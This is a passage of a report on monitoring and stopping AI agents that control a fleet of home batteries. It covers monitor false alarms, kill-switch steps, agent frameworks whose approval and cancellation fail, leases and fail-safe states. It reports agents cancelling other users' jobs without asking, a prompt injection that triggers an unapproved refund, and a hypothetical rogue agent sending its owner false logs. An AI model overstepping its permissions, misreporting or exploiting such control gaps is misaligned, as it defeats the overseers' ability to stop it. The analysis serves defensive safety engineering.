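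The simulation also covers only active power, not voltage, so a monitor of this kind would have had no voltage limit to enforce when rising voltage brought down the Spanish and Portuguese grids. The test also leaves out the case of an outdated network map, like the one MISO had in 2003. With such a map, TwinGridShield could approve commands after checking them against a layout that was no longer accurate.

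### When every single command is permitted

Rafy evaluated single actions and left sequences of actions for future work. This gap matters a great deal for a fleet. In the battery illustration, a change of 5 kW is within every battery's limits, so no local controller would block it. But if the agent sends that change to all 20,000 batteries at once, the fleet's output changes by 100 MW.

Simulating each command separately does not solve this. Suppose a power line has 10 MW of spare capacity, and the agent commands 20,000 batteries to make changes that would each use 0.005 MW of it. If the monitor checks each command against the same snapshot of the grid, they all pass, even though together they would use 100 MW, ten times the spare capacity.

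The company therefore needs a limit on the sum of the changes. Suppose it allows the fleet's output to change by at most 10 MW in any minute:

|Δ*p*₁ + Δ*p*₂ + … + Δ*p*₂₀₀₀₀| ≤ 10 MW

where Δ*p*₁ is the change in the first battery's power, and so on. The earlier limit of 0.5 kW per minute on every battery would also guarantee this, but it would slow down each battery even when the others were idle. Under the combined limit, 2,000 batteries can change by 5 kW each within a minute if the other 18,000 stay as they are.

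The one advantage of the individual limit is that the equipment in each garage can enforce it without a connection. The combined limit needs a single point that every command passes through, such as the supervisory system. The combined limit also has to cover the 24-hour schedules. If 20,000 batteries are all scheduled to start discharging at 18:00, checking live commands at that time is too late, so the monitor has to add up the schedules before the batteries store them.

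The company would also need a limit for each district or power line, because opposite changes in the north and south cancel out in a fleet-wide total. The monitor must also cap the total change, because a limit on the rate of change still allows a change of 100 MW over ten minutes.

### Several agents on one resource

Even a perfect combined limit covers only one company's devices. If a second company runs another 20,000 batteries on the same grid and both companies' agents react to the same price, each company's monitor can approve a change of 10 MW per minute while the total change on the grid is 20 MW per minute.

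Similar agents are likely to react alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a test in which language model agents saw the same record of an earlier success, and in all 24 runs every agent chose the same option. The researchers also tried giving each agent a private random number and a rule to choose the other option if the number was low. Battery companies could similarly have each battery wait a random time of up to ten minutes before changing its power, which would spread a 100 MW change out to about 10 MW per minute.

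In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when agents serve different people who share a limited resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. In each, they compared a single coordinator that served everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent.

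The teams did worse than the coordinator in every setting. In the computing scenarios, teams of agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could message each other and 7% when they could not, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Larger teams often left the work undone. With the smaller model Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, though runs where this happened usually scored higher.

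Agents also sometimes completed transactions before reading relevant messages. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request. The agent that completed the transaction had almost always been sent this request, but had read it in only 47% to 67% of cases. The researchers added an automatic check that blocked the transaction until the agent had read its messages. When they reran failed cases with Opus 5, 73% succeeded with the check and about 46% without it. Letting only a lead agent complete the transaction made almost no difference.

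None of these scenarios involved physical devices, so the percentages are not evidence of how agents would manage batteries. Separate agents also do not always do worse, since with better instructions the clinic teams booked more urgent patients correctly than the coordinator did. The check on unread messages is probably the most useful result for a power grid, because it works without the agents' cooperation. A grid company could similarly refuse a new schedule from any fleet whose agent had not yet loaded the latest limit for its power line. It could also add up the schedules of all the fleets, which no fleet's own monitor can do.

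A single coordinator avoids conflicts between agents, but an error in it affects every device at once. The company with 20,000 batteries and one agent has both this advantage and this risk.

### Fewer than one real alarm in a hundred

Monitors also make mistakes, and a low error rate can still produce many false alarms when harmful commands are rare. Suppose one in a million of the battery agent's 5.76 million daily commands is harmful, or 5.76 a day. Suppose also that a monitor detects 90% of the harmful commands and raises a false alarm on 0.01% of the harmless ones. It would produce about 5.2 real alarms and 576 false ones a day, so about one alarm in 112 would be real.

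In general, if *p* is the share of commands that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *q* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*dp* / (*dp* + *q*(1 − *p*))

Because *p* is so small here, raising the detection rate *d* from 90% to 100% only increases the share of real alarms from 0.9% to 1.0%. To make half of the alarms real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of about 110. CISA and its partners tell owners to find out how an AI system's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones.

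Even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% may be optimistic. TwinGridShield blocked none of the 539 safe proposals in Rafy's main test, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, the battery fleet would produce 28,800 false alarms a day.

The best-known guidance in the process industries on how many alarms a person can handle is ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) describes ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682:2023 as aligned with EEMUA 191. The table compares the two documents' figures with the 581 alarms a day in the example. The EEMUA figures come from a summary by the equipment maker ABB, and the daily figures come from Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*. The definition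 of a flood comes from IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics*, which draws on both ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191.

| Measure | Guidance | Battery example |
|---|---|---|
| Average in steady operation (EEMUA 191) | Fewer than 1 in 10 minutes | 4 in 10 minutes |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset (EEMUA 191) | Fewer than 10 | Depends on the upset |
| Daily total for one operator (typical industry values) | Target below 288, action needed above 432 | 581 |
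| Alarm flood (ISA-18.2 and EEMUA) | For example, more than 10 in 10 minutes | Not on an average day |

Two operators sharing the alarms equally would each receive about 290 a day, still slightly above the daily target and twice the EEMUA average. They would also receive the ordinary alarms from batteries and communication links.

People who receive mostly useless alarms learn to ignore them. In September 1998, explosions at a gas plant in Australia killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. According to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, investigators found that the plant's operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. The battery monitor would produce more alarms a day than that.

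A second monitor can filter the first one's alarms. If it detects 90% of harmful commands, has a false-alarm rate of 1% and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, about ten alarms a day remain and nearly half of them are real. But the two monitors together detect only 81% of harmful commands, so about one harmful command a day gets through instead of one every two days. If both monitors rely on the same model or the same readings, their errors coincide and the second removes far fewer false alarms.

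The monitor can refuse many commands without raising an alarm for the operator. It leaves the battery on its last setpoint for five minutes and records the refusal. If each of the 576 false refusals leaves a battery 5 kW off its correct setpoint, the error adds up to 240 kWh a day, which is trivial for batteries that can deliver 100 MWh in an hour. The same policy would be dangerous for a reactor if the refused command would have increased the cooling, so there the monitor has to hand control to a fallback.

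The company can then reserve alarms for combined effects. The agent sends 288 rounds of commands a day, so a monitor that checks each round's total effect with the same 0.01% false-alarm rate would raise a false alarm about once every 35 days. That is rare enough for an operator to take each alarm seriously. But refusing the agent's next round would not undo an error that had already reached the batteries, because their stored schedules could continue it for up to 24 hours.

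## Making a stop command reach every device

The company has to stop more than the agent to end such an error. "Stop" can mean any of five steps, and each can leave something running.

### Five kinds of stop

| What the company stops | How | What can still carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Shut down the program that chooses commands | Queued commands and stored schedules |
| Queued tasks | Delete the commands waiting in the cloud service | New commands from the agent, and stored schedules |
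| The agent's credentials | Withdraw the digital keys that let it command batteries | Commands that have already passed the permission check, and stored schedules |
| Stored schedules | Tell each local controller to delete its copy | The last setpoint, and every battery that is offline |
| The equipment | Order each inverter to zero output | Every battery that is offline |

Suppose the company shuts down the model at 18:01, just after the agent has sent its 18:00 commands. No new setpoint arrives at 18:05, so each battery follows its stored schedule. If the schedule has one value for every five minutes, each battery still has 287 setpoints to carry out, the last of them at 17:55 the next day. Across the fleet, the batteries would carry out 5.74 million setpoints after the shutdown.

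It is safer to withdraw the agent's credentials first, then empty the queue, and then cancel the stored schedules. If the company deletes the schedules while the agent still has its credentials, the agent may send new schedules to fill the gap. Emptying the queue stops commands that passed the permission check before the company withdrew the credentials. Shutting down the model is less urgent, because after the withdrawal it can't command any device unless it has other credentials that the company has overlooked.

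Halting the batteries is a separate decision from cancelling their schedules. After the company cancels a battery's schedule, the local controller can keep running the battery for the household. Setting all 20,000 batteries to zero power at once could itself harm the grid.

### Stop functions that don't stop

Even the steps that involve only software can fail. Developers usually build an agent on a framework, a package of ready-made code that calls the model, runs its tools, and offers ways to pause a run for approval, cancel it or limit its time. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these functions do what their names suggest. Khan, an independent researcher in London, set four conditions:

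- **Approval:** while a person is deciding, no action that needs approval takes place.
- **Rejection:** an action that the person rejects never takes place.
- **Resumption:** each action takes place at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
- **Cancellation and timeout:** once the framework has reported that a run is over, none of the run's actions takes effect.

An action counts as taken once the software can no longer take it back, for example when it hands over an email for delivery. The frameworks' makers do not formally promise to meet any of these conditions. Khan inferred them from the frameworks' documentation and from what an operator would reasonably expect.

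Khan wrote a small test program that used no language model for each condition, and set the pass/fail rule before running it. In the table, "yes" means the failure occurred in at least one tested set-up.

| Framework | Action ran during an approval pause | Action ran twice after resuming | Action took effect after cancellation | Action took effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
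| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no such pause | No result | Yes | Overran the deadline, then took effect |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CrewAI has no approval pause, because it asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run. All five frameworks that do pause for approval let an action through during the pause, because they run several branches of work at once and a request for approval pauses only its own branch. Suppose the battery company wants its operator to approve a new plan before any battery changes. If the framework handles the approval request on one branch and the southern group's new setpoints on another, the southern batteries change while the operator is still reading. A faster operator would not help, because the action finishes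 before the framework can accept an answer.

Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out when this happens. All 577 actions that ran in the same step as the approval request took place during the pause. None of the 363 later actions on the request's own branch did, and neither did any of the 331 actions due in a later step on other branches. A developer can therefore avoid the problem by placing every sensitive action after the approval. This is harder when a language model selects at run time which tools to call together.

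Whether cancellation worked depended on how the tool ran, which an operator would never see. In the five Python frameworks, an action still took effect after cancellation if the tool ran on a worker thread, a separate line of execution inside the program. Cancellation worked in the three frameworks where Khan also tried a tool that the program could interrupt. The timeout results are less uniform, partly because two of the frameworks have no built-in time limit for a run and Khan had to impose one from outside. OpenAI's framework does not allow a time limit on a tool that it could not interrupt, which shows that designers can avoid this failure.

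### Live models and an external gate

Khan tested whether real models trigger the approval failure by running four of them on LangGraph, 300 times each, on three tasks chosen because they had caused trouble in earlier trials. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the sensitive action took place during the approval pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's model for none. The failure occurred every time a model requested the sensitive action together with another tool call. With GPT-4o, it also occurred in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js.

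The 18% comes from a test program in which Khan put the approval on one branch and the sensitive action on another, so the failure followed automatically whenever a model made its calls together. It does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. On a customer-service benchmark that Khan did not write, two models made 71 groups of calls that included a sensitive action, and none also included a harmless lookup. Khan also collected 13 public reports of failed stops from users and developers, and none describes an action that happened while someone was deciding whether to allow it.

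Khan also found that when a task required two separate consequential actions, such as releasing software and notifying customers, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. This result is more worrying for a fleet because an agent in charge of thousands of devices routinely takes many consequential actions at once.

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a program outside the framework that every action has to pass through. It holds an action until a person has decided, and refuses duplicates, rejected actions and anything from a cancelled run. With SoundGate in place, no action went through early in any of the 1,200 live runs, and it also blocked every other failure in the table. It adds about a millisecond to each action.

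SoundGate also works if the agent has been tricked. Khan hid an instruction in a customer's message telling the agent to issue a refund, and ran four models 100 times each. The refund went out during the approval pause in 121 runs without SoundGate and in none with it.

Khan argues that a framework needs such a checkpoint if it runs branches in parallel and an approval pauses only one of them. Without one, the framework must either hold back every other action until the person has decided or let some actions through. But SoundGate protects only against actions that pass through it, and Rafy's proof for TwinGridShield depends on the same condition. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to SoundGate, that tool can act without approval.

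### When the action is physical

All of Khan's tests involved software, where blocking an agent's further actions, such as sending emails, is usually enough. But a battery keeps following its setpoint and schedule after the agent is blocked, until a new message reaches it.

A single approved message can also contain a whole day of actions. SoundGate, running in the cloud, would check a 24-hour schedule only once, as the schedule left the cloud. The battery would then carry out 287 further setpoints without another check by SoundGate. For a stop command to affect them, the local controller has to check whether the agent still has permission when each setpoint comes due.

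Messages can arrive in the wrong order. A setpoint sent at 18:00 but held in a queue for two minutes may reach the battery after a stop command sent at 18:01. If the controller follows whichever message arrived last, the battery will start discharging again. The company can prevent this by numbering each period of permission. If the agent's commands carry the number 41 and the stop command raises the number to 42, the controller rejects anything marked 41, however late it arrives. The agent can resume only after an authorised person issues it a new number.

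Equipment keeps running while an operator decides whether to approve a command, so an approval should expire when the measurements behind it go out of date. On an unreliable network, commands that state a target are safer than commands that state a change, because duplicates can be harmless. A battery that receives "discharge at 3 kW" twice does the same as one that receives it once, but a second "discharge 1 kW more" increases the discharge again.

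### The two generals problem

Suppose the operator tells all 20,000 batteries to delete their schedules, and 19,500 confirm. For each of the other 500, the operator can't tell whether it missed the command or obeyed it and lost its connection before it could reply.

Repeating the command helps only against random losses. If each message had an independent 2% chance of getting lost, three attempts would miss an average of 0.16 batteries across the fleet. But the 400 offline batteries are cut off by broken broadband lines and unplugged routers, so they miss every copy.

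The problem is worse if devices have to stop together. Suppose the northern batteries are discharging 30 MW while the southern ones charge at 30 MW, for a net output of zero. If only one group stops, the grid suddenly has 30 MW too much or too little. Each group should therefore stop only if it has confirmation that the other will stop too. The north can send a message proposing to stop at 18:10, but it needs a reply to confirm that the message arrived. The south then needs confirmation that its reply arrived, and so on.

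Making two groups of devices stop together over a network that may lose messages is an example of the two generals problem, named after two armies that can win only if they attack together and whose messengers the enemy may capture. No number of confirmations solves it. Suppose some procedure guaranteed that the groups always stop together or not at all, and take the version with the fewest messages. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so it does the same thing either way. The receiver must also do the same thing either way, because the procedure never lets one group stop alone. The procedure would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that no shorter version exists. The only remaining possibility is a procedure with no messages, and then neither group can find out that the operator wants a stop.

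Most attempts to stop the fleet will still succeed, but no exchange of messages can always leave every party certain. The company can instead measure coverage, the share of devices on which a stop command takes effect within a stated time. If 98% of the batteries are online and the command takes effect on all of them within 30 seconds, coverage at that point is 98%. The share of batteries that have confirmed is a lower bound on coverage, since some will have stopped without replying.

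Operators also need to know the coverage in each district. The 2 MW from the 400 offline batteries is probably harmless if they are spread over a region. But if one broadband failure has cut off 400 of the 500 batteries in a single district, coverage there is only 20%, even though fleet-wide coverage is still 98%.

### Leases

A lease is temporary permission to control a device, and it expires unless somebody renews it. Suppose each battery's local controller may follow the agent's setpoints and schedule only until a stated time, such as 18:15, and the company keeps extending that time. To stop the fleet, the company stops renewing the leases. By 18:15 every battery with a working controller will have stopped following the agent, even if no message can reach it. The operator doesn't need to know which batteries are offline or wait for any of them to confirm.

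This works only if the local controller enforces the lease by itself and the agent cannot renew it. Renewals should come from a separate service that the operator controls. Each renewal should give the time the lease expires rather than a duration, because a renewal "for 15 minutes" that spends ten minutes in a queue would let the battery run ten minutes too long. The battery's clock must also be accurate, because a clock that is ten minutes slow would have the same effect.

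Leases rely on clocks instead of messages, so they don't contradict the two generals result, but some batteries will stop when they don't need to. Leases also don't keep the two groups in step. If renewals reach the north but not the south, only the south stops.

The battery company's stored schedule already works something like a lease, because it runs out after 24 hours. A shorter lease ends the agent's influence on a disconnected battery sooner, but causes more needless stops when the network fails while the agent is working properly.

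The trade-off can be worked out for the fleet. Suppose the average loss of connection lasts 30 minutes. For 400 batteries to be offline at any moment, about 800 outages must begin every hour, or 19,200 a day. Suppose also that an outage is equally likely to end in any given minute, however long it has already lasted. The share of outages that last longer than a lease of *L* minutes is then

*e*^(−*L*/30)

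where *e* is about 2.718. The table assumes that the company renews so often that each lease is practically full when a connection fails.

| Lease | Offline batteries still following the agent at any moment | Offline batteries that have stopped | Needless stops a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 61 | 339 | 16,300 |
| 15 minutes | 157 | 243 | 11,600 |
| 1 hour | 346 | 54 | 2,600 |
| 4 hours | 400 | 0 | 6 |
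| 24 hours | 400 | 0 | 0 |

With a 15-minute lease, more than half of the offline batteries have already stopped by the time anyone orders a stop, but batteries stop needlessly more than 11,000 times a day. A four-hour lease almost eliminates needless stops, but it lets a disconnected battery follow a faulty schedule for most of an evening. Real outages would be less regular, and a battery may be offline for weeks when a householder changes broadband provider, so even a long lease would cause some needless stops.

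A needless stop does little harm if the battery goes back to serving its own household, but it could do a lot if the device is a pump that keeps a cellar dry, so the right lease length depends on the device. The time until harm sets an upper limit. In the earlier example, about 6 minutes 10 seconds passed between the start of the fault and the operator's decision. If the harm takes 20 minutes to develop, the lease can last just under 14 minutes. If it takes five minutes, no lease is short enough to help, and the company has to rely on fixed limits in the local controller.

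The most serious weakness of a lease is that the renewal service can fail. All 20,000 leases then lapse within minutes of each other, although nothing is wrong with the agent or the batteries. Even planned interruptions can be long. *Planned solar outage* (AusNet, 2026) describes a June upgrade to the platform that AusNet, a network company in the Australian state of Victoria, uses to manage rooftop solar in an emergency. The outage lasted 43 hours. A second renewal service on separate servers would make a mass lapse less likely, and giving the leases different expiry times would spread it out.

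The company could also reduce the agent's authority in steps. After five minutes without a renewal, the battery might refuse new setpoints from the agent but keep following its schedule, and after an hour it might drop the schedule too. This would avoid most of the needless stops and still limit how long a faulty schedule can run. It would not stop a schedule that is harmful from the first minute, which is another reason for the monitor to add up the schedules before the batteries store them.

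### Australia's rooftop solar

Australia has used mass stop commands on hundreds of thousands of rooftop solar systems, although no AI agent is involved. On a mild, sunny weekend, rooftop solar can supply nearly all of a region's electricity. At one point on 31 December 2023, it produced 101.7% of what South Australia was using. The grid still needs some large generators to keep the voltage and frequency steady, and these cannot run below a minimum output. If there is too little demand left for them, somebody has to turn the solar down using the emergency backstop. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the rules for the national electricity market, describes the backstop as a last resort in *Minimum system load governance and market arrangements* (2026).

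South Australia has required new solar systems to accept a remote disconnection command since September 2020. The state's network company used the command in November 2022, after a storm cut South Australia off from the rest of the national grid. According to PV Tech's *SA Power Networks to test emergency solar shutdown capability across South Australia*, the company believes this helped keep the system stable.

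The market operator, AEMO, measured two sources of failure in such commands in *Learnings from industry implementation of emergency backstop mechanisms for distributed resources* (2025). In the first months of a new scheme, installers set up only 30% to 50% of systems correctly. After two or three years the share is usually 70% to 80%, a level that Victoria reached within nine months by learning from other states. When a network company sends the command to a large number of correctly set up systems at once, 70% to 85% respond. Once the setup rate reaches 70% to 80%, about 50% to 68% of all the systems that should respond may do so.

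If the battery fleet did as badly, between 6,400 and 10,000 batteries, with a combined power of 32 to 50 MW, would not respond to a stop command. The fleet would probably do better, because one company chose the equipment and each battery carries out a new setpoint every five minutes, which confirms that its connection works. A solar system may go a year without receiving a command. In that time the owner may have switched internet provider or changed the settings, or the manufacturer may have updated the software. The network companies list all of these as likely reasons that systems don't respond. The fleet's advantage is smaller if its stop command takes a different route from its setpoints, because the company seldom uses that route either.

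The solar commands were also slow. AEMO wants a response within about 60 minutes, but devices that depended on four manufacturers' servers took one to three hours, and some took six. The share of devices that respond within the target time may therefore be lower than the overall response rates. The grid operator's command could not reach these devices without the manufacturers' servers, yet no regulation required the manufacturers to keep those servers reliable. The battery company would be in the same position if its stop command had to pass through the inverter manufacturer's servers.

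AEMO recommends that designers specify what a device does when it loses its signal. This is the part of the Australian system most like a lease. When AEMO analysed a real activation in February 2024, it counted the solar systems that had correctly fallen back to a preset limit separately from those that had carried out the command.

South Australia also has a method that doesn't need the internet: the network company can raise the voltage on local lines until solar inverters reduce their output or disconnect. AEMO says this was crucial to keeping the state's grid secure on two occasions. The signal travels over the same wires as the power, so it reaches every connected inverter. But the method is crude, and engineers first have to check that the higher voltage won't damage customers' equipment. The last resort is to disconnect whole neighbourhoods that are sending power back into the grid,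 which leaves residents without electricity.

Several parties may also command the same device. A network company can limit a household's exports while an energy retailer responds to prices and the manufacturer changes settings remotely. AEMO's *2025 transition plan for system security* (2025) warns that Australia's national market has no uniform order of precedence among these signals, so a security command is not guaranteed to override a commercial one. The battery company can settle this for its own agent with numbered permissions, but not for a household whose battery also receives commands from other parties.

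State laws establish the backstops, and AEMC notes that the national rules don't explicitly require network companies to provide them, while performance and the ways of measuring it differ between regions. New South Wales is only now phasing in its requirement, starting in late 2026, according to the NSW Government's *Emergency backstop mechanism*. In South Australia, the network company held its latest annual drill on 25 August 2026. SA Power Networks' *Have you noticed a short disruption to your solar today?* explains that the drill covered about 100,000 customers, for less than an hour each, and checked whether their systems switched off and came back on.

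### Cutting power to the data centre

If nobody can stop an agent through software, people often suggest switching off the computers it runs on. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, Brown University, 28 October 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this both quickly and legally by cutting the electricity.

Colgan and colleagues list six measures in order of escalation: monitoring the agent, voluntarily withdrawing its credentials or network access, shutting down the model, shutting down the data centre with its operator's cooperation, forcing internet companies to disconnect the site, and cutting the electricity. Each can fail, for example because the agent holds credentials nobody knows about or because copies of it are running on computers the developer doesn't control.

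A power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous agent on hardware that the authorities can identify. In the report's example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model and runs it in rented data centre space. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations and sends its owner false logs. The model's developer cannot control the firm's version, so the authorities have to act on the building. They would most likely need a court order, which takes time.

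Even a lawful order to disconnect a data centre from the grid might not switch it off, because data centres have their own backup power. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The authorities would also have to find the right building, which is difficult because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many smaller and less visible sites could do it. Colgan and colleagues consider a power cut unlikely to work at all if the agent can move to other computers faster than officials can issue an order. They add that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

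The battery company has easier options because it owns the supervisory system that every command passes through and can block the agent there. Cutting power at the data centre would be a slow way to shut down the model. If the cloud service that sends cancellations runs in the same building, the company would also no longer be able to cancel the stored schedules.

Leases would change that outcome. If the renewal service went down with the data centre, every battery on a 15-minute lease would stop following the agent within 15 minutes. If the service ran elsewhere, the operator could get the same result by ending the renewals. Either way, up to 100 MW of batteries would change what they were doing within the same 15 minutes.

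## What equipment should do when the agent is removed

When a battery's lease lapses, the battery can drop to zero power, keep discharging at 3 kW, or start serving only its own household, and thousands of others may make the same change in the same minute. Engineers prepare for this by choosing a safe state, a condition in which people can leave the equipment without the agent and the danger won't grow. Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, gives examples from several industries, and many of them require something other than switching the equipment off. An oil platform should shut down, but an aircraft should fly on to the nearest suitable airport, a nuclear plant should keep its cooling water running, and a car's airbag should inflate.

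### Safe does not always mean off

The obvious safe state for an escalator is stationary, because it then works as a staircase, but the way it stops also affects riders' safety. Perez describes the "glide stop" that Washington's transit authority used for ordinary halts, which brought the steps to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres) so that riders kept their balance. An emergency stop is immediate and can itself injure people.

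In a reactor whose contents give off heat, the valve that feeds in raw material should close while the cooling pump keeps running. A single command to turn everything off would correctly close the valve but dangerously stop the pump. Lundteigen adds that some chemical processes have to continue until a particular reaction finishes, because interrupting them could cause a runaway reaction.

An office ventilation system can normally be on or off without much harm, but in a fire, running fans can supply the flames with air and carry smoke into other rooms. On industrial sites, the fire and gas system therefore stops the fans and closes the duct dampers, though it may also have to start some fans, such as those that clear smoke from an escape route. An agent that detected stale air and switched the ventilation back on would undo this protection, so the fire system has to be able to override the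 agent.

The safe state for an overheating battery is disconnected, while a healthy one can stay at zero power or serve its household. But 20,000 batteries that are each in a safe state can still leave the grid short of power. When no state is safe in every situation, Lundteigen recommends choosing the one that suits the most critical operating mode. For the fleet, that is probably a cold evening when the batteries are discharging at full power, which favors a gradual change to serving households over an immediate drop to zero.

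### Escalators, plants, railways and agents

Perez sorts stops into four kinds according to what makes them difficult. The battery fleet has some of each.

| Kind of stop | Perez's example | Main difficulty | In the battery illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | Somebody has to press the button | A householder switches off one battery |
| Sequenced | Process plant | An abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent | The company withdraws credentials before it cancels schedules |
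| Networked | Railway | Stopping one train changes what is safe for the others | Halting one district changes the flow on its neighbours' lines |
| Agentic | AI agent using tools and cloud services | Several firms each control a part, and the agent may work around the stop | The model supplier, cloud provider and battery company can each stop only their own part |

Railways faced the network problem in the nineteenth century. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, if a train stopped on the line, its rear guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and clip detonators to the rail. These small charges exploded under the wheels of the next train. A driver who heard one had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. A lease follows the same principle, because a device loses permission to continue when it receives no signal.

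Passengers are sometimes safer if a train continues to the next station than if it stops at once. On current British trains, an alarm that a passenger pulls between stations alerts the driver without applying the brakes, so the driver can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out. That works only if passengers know that somebody has received the alarm. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

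### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains them for a robot arm. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings it to rest under control and leaves the power on. Schneider Electric notes that a machine's risk assessment and functional requirements determine which of these stops it must have.

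A home battery could use all three stop categories. A category 0 stop would open its switch while 3 kW was flowing. A category 1 stop would reduce the power to zero over, say, 30 seconds and then open the switch. A category 2 stop would reduce the power to zero but leave the battery connected, ready to start again. According to the sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category*, category 2 is not permitted for emergency stops, probably because a machine that still has power can move again. A battery left connected at zero has the same weakness if the agent still has valid credentials, because the agent's next setpoint will restart it.

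The standard covers one machine at a time. A company could fit a good category 0 stop to every battery and still cause trouble by triggering all 20,000 stops at once.

### Why a lost signal often means shutdown

Many industrial plants rely on a safety instrumented system, rather than their ordinary controls, to reach a safe state. This is a separate set of sensors, controllers and actuators used only to detect dangerous conditions and bring the plant to a safe state or keep it there. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the international standard for these systems in the process industry, sets requirements for everything from specification to maintenance.

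Lundteigen uses a pressurized tank to illustrate one safety function. A dedicated sensor measures the pressure, and a dedicated controller compares it with a fixed limit. If the pressure exceeds the limit, the controller typically switches off the signal to a small electrically operated valve, which makes the main shutdown valve close. A spring can supply the force that closes the main valve.

In this arrangement, the plant can run only while the signal is present. If someone cuts the cable, the power fails, or the controller breaks down, the signal disappears and the spring closes the valve. If the designers had instead used a signal to close the valve, a cut cable would leave the tank unprotected, and nobody might notice until the pressure rose. Engineers call equipment fail-safe if foreseeable faults such as these put it into its safe state automatically. The drawback is false trips, in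 which a fault such as a loose wire stops a plant that is working normally.

However, a spring cannot perform some safety actions, such as pumping cooling water. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes passive protection, such as removing power, from active protection, such as emergency cooling. Active protection needs electricity, water or compressed air when these may be failing. HSE therefore counts those supplies as part of the safety system and expects them to be as reliable as the rest of it. The reactor's cooling pump would thus need a backup supply.

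In the same guidance, HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action on one demand in ten, and at best on one in a hundred. Standards grade automatic safety functions from level 1 to level 4. Among functions that act only occasionally, a level 1 function may fail on between one demand in ten and one in a hundred, and a level 3 function on between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. A person responding to an alarm therefore provides about as much protection as the weakest grade of automatic function.

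HSE also regards any learning system that directly controls a process as novel, so its owner must assess its risks specifically. In any case, the agent should not be able to change the safety system's limits. If it could, a single bad command could disable the safety functions, violating Lundteigen's requirement that a fault elsewhere must not do so.

### Four things to do without the agent

Losing the agent is usually not dangerous in itself, so it does not trigger a safety system. The local controller therefore needs an instruction for this case, and four are common.

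| Instruction | Where it works | Where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off | An escalator | A reactor that needs cooling |
| Hold the last setpoint | A room at 21 °C | A tank that is filling |
| Follow a default schedule | A car that charges overnight | A night when the grid is short of power |
| Pass to a fallback controller | A distillation column returning to ordinary control | Equipment the fallback can no longer recover |

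Shutting off a locomotive led to a disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. Perez recounts how an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town, with too few hand brakes to hold it. The train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. This was a sensible way to deal with the fire, but with the locomotive off, the air pressure that had helped hold the train slowly leaked away. The train rolled into the town, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people.

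Holding the last setpoint avoids sudden changes, so it suits short interruptions in stable equipment. But a setpoint chosen for the next five minutes may be wrong within an hour. If an agent leaves a valve partly open when the water in a 10 m high tank is at 8 m and rising by 0.1 m a minute, the tank overflows 20 minutes later.

A milder version of this happened to owners of Eight Sleep's connected beds on 20 October 2025, when a large part of Amazon's cloud service failed. The beds rely on a cloud-hosted learning algorithm to regulate their temperature. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243* records reports that the beds stayed at their previous settings and that users could not change those settings. BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025) quotes one user whose partner's side had set itself to 110 °F (43 °C) and could not be turned down, which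 suggests that not every bed held its setting. Other people's beds were stuck in a sitting position. According to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds*, one woman unplugged her bed.

Unplugging the bed was a category 0 stop that needed no password and was safe for a bed. The next day the company began to release an "outage mode" that lets the app reach the bed over Bluetooth, so that users can switch it off, change the temperature or flatten the base. The person in the bed still has to wake up to use it, which would be unnecessary if the bed returned to a neutral temperature after ten minutes without contact.

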